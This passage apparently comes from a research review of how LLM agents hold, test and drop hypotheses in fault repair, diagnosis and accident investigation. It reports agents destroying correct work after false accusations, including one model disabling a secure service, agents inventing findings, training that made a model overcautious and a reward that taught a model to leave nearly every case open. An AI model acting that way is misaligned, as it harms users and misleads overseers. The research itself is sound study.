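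Part of that advantage comes from better first guesses. The true fault was among OntoAct's first three suspects in 25 of the 36 factories, compared with 4 for IfR. The "elimination" tasks come closest to testing whether an agent will give up a favoured hypothesis, because the fault is of a kind the records never mention and the agent has to rule out the familiar explanations. IfR repaired at least as many factories as OntoAct on these tasks at all three factory sizes. OntoAct's few failed repairs are better evidence that it drops bad hypotheses, but Lee and colleagues compared whole agents, so they can't attribute this to the refutation rule alone.

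OntoAct's rule would also have to be less strict in medicine. It rejects a hypothesis after one contrary reading, which is reasonable when a simulator supplies exact readings. But an agent that was 95% sure of appendicitis should still be about 50% sure after a negative CT scan, and the rule would make it discard the diagnosis.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, let findings count for and against each candidate instead. Their setting is traditional Chinese medicine, in which a practitioner matches a patient's signs to a "syndrome". The protocol works like this:

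1. The model lists candidate syndromes.
2. It marks every finding as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to every candidate.
3. A candidate survives only if more findings support it than oppose it, and at least half the candidates must fail before the model may conclude.
4. The model gives the best-supported survivors on a single line in a fixed format.

On 200 cases, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of two Qwen3 models by 0.09 to 0.12. The DeepSeek gain came entirely from cases in which the model would otherwise have kept reasoning without reaching an answer, so it isn't evidence that rejecting candidates improves a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues attribute the Qwen losses to the format, which confines the answer to the listed candidates. The main benefit for Kimi K3 was consistency, as the standard deviation of its syndrome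 scores between runs fell from 0.218 to 0.007.

Counting findings also ignores how strong they are. Suppose pain in the lower right abdomen and nausea each have a likelihood ratio of 2 for appendicitis, and the negative scan has a ratio of 0.053. Counting would keep appendicitis by two findings to one, although the three ratios multiply to about 0.21, which should cut its odds nearly fivefold. A model could also meet the quota by rejecting pancreatitis and diverticulitis without ever seriously challenging its preferred diagnosis.

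In a second experiment, which is closer to the problem of invented evidence, Liu and colleagues adapted the protocol to mathematics problems that contained planted false premises. The protocol caught 89.8% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 6.8% of the true ones. However, a model can check a mathematical premise against the other numbers in the problem, while an invented finding of tenderness may not conflict with anything else in a patient's record.

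### Keeping observations apart from the agent's own words

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe an agent that learns rules about its surroundings and strictly limits what can count as support for them. One of their examples is a compound that decomposes at a lower temperature than the agent expects.

1. The agent predicts what an action will do, then acts.
2. If the real outcome differs from the prediction, the agent proposes hypotheses of the form "under condition C, action A produces Y". It may keep several at once, for example that the temperature, the heating time or the vessel caused the decomposition.
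3. Before it runs an experiment, it fixes which outcomes would support a hypothesis and which would count against it. If the required condition never occurred, or the outcome is missing, the experiment counts as neither.
4. A hypothesis may guide actions only after independent tests have supported it in separate episodes and, where the rule is general, on different objects.
5. Counterexamples narrow a rule, suspend it or retire it. The record of evidence remains, so a reader can trace each change.

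Two further restrictions prevent circular support. The event that suggested a hypothesis can't by itself qualify it for use, and a success that the agent achieved by following a rule doesn't count as new support for that rule. The second restriction would stop some self-reinforcing errors, but it wouldn't help an agent that wrongly decides a service is broken, stops using it, and so never sees a counterexample.

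One test directly measures whether the agent gives up a belief. In a simple maze world, one coloured key opens a door for 20 episodes, and then a different key does, unannounced. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, EvoBelief's success rate went from 62% before the switch to 95% after it in one version of the maze, from 78% to 82% in another, and from 83% to 78% in a third. The agent was still learning the rules in the early episodes, which lowers the success rates from before the switch. Still, it dropped a rule that had worked many times and found the replacement. An otherwise matched agent that couldn't use learned rules solved almost nothing in the first two versions.

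A diagnostic agent can't follow the whole procedure, since a patient's illness can't be repeated in a fresh batch of episodes. Wang and colleagues also point out that settings with random variation would need statistical tests instead of simple counts. But a hospital's scaffold could use the same bookkeeping, counting something as evidence only if it came from a real result and treating a test that never took place as inconclusive.

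*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a registry that keeps a separate log for each hypothesis a research agent proposes. Software can add entries to a log but not delete them, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so tampering would show. The agent states a probability when it proposes a hypothesis and again each time it attaches evidence. The software marks a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. In one run, an agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation for how atoms are arranged in a family of crystals. After testing, it lowered the probability to 0.14 and recorded the explanation as refuted.

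The registry offers little protection against invented evidence, because the agent itself certifies that a computed result is trustworthy and decides how far the result should move its belief. If the agent invented a result and certified it, the invented result would be stored in the registry. An auditor could at least see from the log which entry had moved the belief. The researchers suggest replacing the agent's own certification with automatic checks or a separate auditing agent.

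They compared the protocol with a planning-style agent that used the same model, GPT-5.5, and ran each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Much of the contrast follows from the set-up, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison also doesn't show that the protocol led to better answers.

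It is a little worrying that every hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended up "supported". The researchers acknowledge that the agent may have reserved high probabilities for good hypotheses or not tested its favourites hard enough. A log can't show which explanation is right, because it contains only the tests the agent chose to run.

### Keeping rival explanations in play

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes the Solution Investigator Agent (SIA), which considers several explanations while it diagnoses mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults by questioning the user. One model plays three roles. The first interviews the user and gives a diagnosis without seeing any list of candidate causes. The second keeps a weighted list of possible causes. The third generates an observation that would count against the leading cause and asks the user about it.

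If a water pump sometimes fails to start, the first part might attribute this to the pressure switch and the second to a worn capacitor in the motor's starting circuit. SIA then looks for a question whose answer would distinguish between these explanations, such as whether the motor hums or stays silent when it fails to start. A hum would suggest that the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch. Even when both parts agree, SIA looks for a rival explanation that it hasn't yet challenged.

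Two of SIA's rules address fabrication. An observation the model has imagined enters the record only if the user's answer supplies it. The second part can overturn the first part's diagnosis only by citing a real observation, which a separate step then verifies. This citation rule protects the first part's diagnosis, however, because that diagnosis stands without meeting the same requirement.

SIA also moves its weights very cautiously. After each answer, it multiplies every weight $w_i$ by a factor $\phi_i$ and rescales:

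$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j}$$

The factors for any two causes can differ at most twofold. In the running example, the formula would lower the probability of appendicitis after a negative scan only from 70% to 54%, when it should fall to 11%. Reaching 11% would take more than four equally unfavourable results. This hardly hurts SIA, because Marozzo and Liò don't treat the weights as probabilities and the weights alone don't decide the diagnosis. A hospital agent that copied the formula and relied on its weights would be far too slow to give up a diagnosis.

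The main test used 100 solved cases from technical forums. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the agents, simulated the user and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 for closeness to the reported solution. SIA averaged 79.2, against 72.8 for the same model when it only reasoned and asked questions. The confidence intervals overlap, but SIA's lead was similar with GPT-5.6 Terra (6.2 points) and Claude Sonnet 5 (7.7 points), so chance is a less likely explanation.

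An agent can list rival hypotheses and still choose badly between them. SIA would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best candidate it had recorded. Tree of Thoughts, which explores many lines of reasoning in parallel, recorded 21 candidates per case to SIA's 9 but averaged only 61.5.

Marozzo and Liò also added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to ten cases. SIA's average score fell from 80 to 76, and it adopted the suggested cause in two of the ten. They tested no other agent this way, so it's unclear whether SIA's design kept the drop small. The choice of model alone can make a large difference, as Xiao and Yu's search experiment showed.

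### Making confident errors expensive

Training can target overconfidence directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained LA-CDM's hypothesis agent with a reward that depends on its stated confidence $c$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log(c) & \text{if the diagnosis is right} \\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the diagnosis has probability $p$ of being right and the agent states a probability $c$, the average reward is $p\log(c) + (1-p)\log(1-c)$, which is highest when $c = p$. The agent therefore does best by stating the true probability that the diagnosis is right.

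After the negative scan in the running example, appendicitis has a probability of 11%. An agent that sticks to the diagnosis and claims 95% confidence gets $\ln(0.95) \approx -0.05$ if it turns out to be right and $\ln(0.05) \approx -3.00$ if it turns out to be wrong. On average that is

$$0.11 \times (-0.05) + 0.89 \times (-3.00) \approx -2.67$$

If it admits to 11% confidence, the average is about −0.35. The overconfident agent loses nearly eight times as much, almost all of it in the cases where it was wrong. (The team rescales the reward for training, so these figures show only the shape of the incentive.)

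Training LA-CDM cut the average gap between the agent's confidence and its accuracy from 0.069 to 0.037, and raised the share of correct hypotheses from 75.7% to 81.9%. The accuracy of its final diagnoses, averaged over the four diseases, rose from 64.5% to 81.3%, while the cost of tests per patient fell from about $1,520 to $1,300. Training rotated among naming the right diagnosis, stating the right confidence and choosing useful tests, so these results don't show how much the confidence reward contributed.

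The calibration figure also pools every step of every case, so an agent could be well calibrated on average and still overconfident in the small share of steps that follow a contradictory result. Detecting this would require calculating the calibration gap for those steps alone.

The reward is also calculated without checking the agent's reasoning, so inventing a finding lowers the reward only if it leads the hypothesis agent to claim too much confidence. That penalty might discourage fabrication indirectly, but Bani-Harouni and colleagues didn't measure this effect.

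### Training an agent to leave a case open

Accident investigators often have to report that they couldn't determine the cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do the same. They assembled 731 cases from reports on transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The model receives a short brief, a few opening items and a list of neutral titles, then requests further evidence over several turns. It marks each hypothesis in a ledger as open, favoured or weakened. At the end, it either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing.

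In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. An unsupervised test after the accident found low compression in one cylinder, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. The trained model left the case open, while the untrained model treated the low compression as proof of engine failure and closed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, even though it wrote that the precise reason for the low compression "could not be determined".

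To test whether a model's decisions depend on the evidence, the team made two versions of cases that the teacher model, GPT-6 Sol, had closed. In one version, they removed the items that GPT-6 Sol's conclusion was based on. In the control version, they removed the same number of other items. A model whose decisions depend on the evidence should close far fewer cases in the first version than in the control.

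| Model | Cases closed without other evidence | Cases closed without the key evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the teacher's investigations | 52% | 26% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Sol, the teacher | 83% | 35% |

These rates come from only 23 cases, but a larger set of 62 showed the same pattern for the trained and untrained models. The teacher's figures overstate its performance because its own citations determined which items counted as key evidence.

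The first round of training also made the model far less likely to present a suspicion as a fact. On 64 test cases, the share of its answers that overstated the evidence fell from 97% to 35%, compared with 91% for Gemini. The rates depend heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, they were 81% before training, 11% after and 55% for Gemini, though the ranking was the same. Training hardly improved the model's ability to find the right cause, which it named in 56% of cases, up from 54%. Gemini named it in 84%.

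The training also made the model too cautious, and it closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. Bi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with one point for a correct decision on whether to close a case and minus one for a wrong one. This raised the figure to 81%, but it also weakened the model's dependence on the evidence, as the table shows. The share of answers that addressed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%.

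Rewarding only outcomes can therefore undo some of what a model learns from good examples. The results were even worse when the team also rewarded good explanations by adding a judge's checklist score to every answer's reward. The model learned to leave nearly every case open and closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

### Agents that give way too easily

If training or instructions only make an agent quicker to back down, it will abandon correct conclusions too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents abandon finished work that is correct. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent has files or services in a correct state, and a later message wrongly blames them for a problem. The agent has no access to the fact that would settle the matter, so the right response is to keep the work and ask for the missing information.

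In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the link to the current one would disable secure connections. It removed the link anyway, and the secure service went down.

Across 14 models running in the Claude Code scaffold, the share of runs in which the agent damaged its work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence that the work was correct. This is the opposite of explaining away a test result, since the agent acknowledges the evidence and then acts against it.

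Where the accusation appeared also mattered. When it was in the project's own background files, agents accepted it and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. This supports the earlier concern about claims an agent receives as background, such as those in a summary.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, which damaged their work in 42% of runs without them. Instructing the agents not to undo verified work without new, independently checkable evidence in the workspace cut the rate to 13%. A gate in the scaffold that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed cut it to 12%. A version of the gate that operated only when the recent conversation showed signs of trouble cut it to 11%.

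Every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have done no damage. The remedies might make agents stubborn when a complaint is justified, which Mao and colleagues leave for future work to test. Their evidence rule still seems right for a diagnostic agent, at least in principle. A negative scan should affect the diagnosis because it is new evidence that anyone can check. If someone just says "You must be wrong", they usually haven't given the agent any such evidence, so it should ask what they have seen.

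### Whether a better scaffold can help at all

The main objection to redesigning agents is that Ríos-García and colleagues attributed only 1.5% of the explained variation in success to the scaffold. Several teams have since tested the effect of design more directly by removing parts of their own agents while keeping the same underlying model.

| What the team removed | Result with it | Result without it |
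|---|---|---|
| SIA's structured investigation of rivals | 79.2 points | 72.8 points |
| SIA's search for contrary observations | 79.2 points | 74.0 points |
| SIA's weight updates | 79.2 points | 78.5 points |
| LA-CDM's hypothesis agent, with both versions trained | 82.3% correct | 78.5% correct |
| EvoBelief's use of learned rules, on new mazes | 69.6% solved | 1.3% solved |
| The case-closing model's ledger (fall in closures when the key evidence is missing) | 26 points | 9 points |

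The scaffold clearly can matter. The EvoBelief figure is so extreme because the mazes contain hidden rules that no model could know beforehand, so it is weak evidence about medicine. Gains of 4 to 6 points are probably more typical. Results also differ between existing scaffolds. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Grok-4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of runs under Claude Code and 43% under OpenCode.

But a good structure doesn't help every model. When Bi and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3.5-9B the ledger format as a prompt, it still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers. Before training, LA-CDM's two-agent design got 64.5% of diagnoses right, while a plain ReAct agent got 74.9%. In one of the three runs with GPT-4.1, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol's agent proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any hypothesis.

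Most of these results fit the explanation that a scaffold helps when software enforces its rules or training has taught the model to follow them, and helps much less when the rules are only stated in a prompt. The two exceptions are the Chinese-medicine protocol, which enforced its rules strictly and still made two models worse, and the plain written instruction against undoing verified work, which did nearly as well as the gates.

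### Whether any remedy reduces fabrication

These teams measured repairs, diagnoses, calibration and damage, but none counted how often an agent invented a finding after a contradictory result. OntoAct and EvoBelief should stop an invented reading from counting as evidence, because their records depend on what the environment returns, but neither team reports how often a model tried to supply one.

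Bi and colleagues came closest to measuring invented evidence. They measured the share of a model's causal claims that cite supporting evidence the model had read. Training on the teacher's investigations raised this share from 26% to 78%, compared with 56% for Gemini. The share would rise if the model invented less evidence, but also if it added citations to claims that were already true or drew fewer bold conclusions from real evidence. In the aircraft case, the model drew a bold conclusion from a real low compression reading.

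Their reinforcement learning directly penalized the model for citing evidence that it hadn't read or that didn't exist, which is one kind of fabrication. Afterwards, 76% of claims were supported, so the penalty brought no visible improvement over the earlier training.

The same experiment could measure invented evidence directly with little extra work. With the key evidence removed, the untrained model still closed 87% of the cases. It may have relied on other evidence, read too much into what was left, or stated facts it had never seen. Checking each claim in those answers against the items the model had read would distinguish these three possibilities. The team could then add an item that contradicts the model's favoured cause and see whether the model states unseen facts more often.
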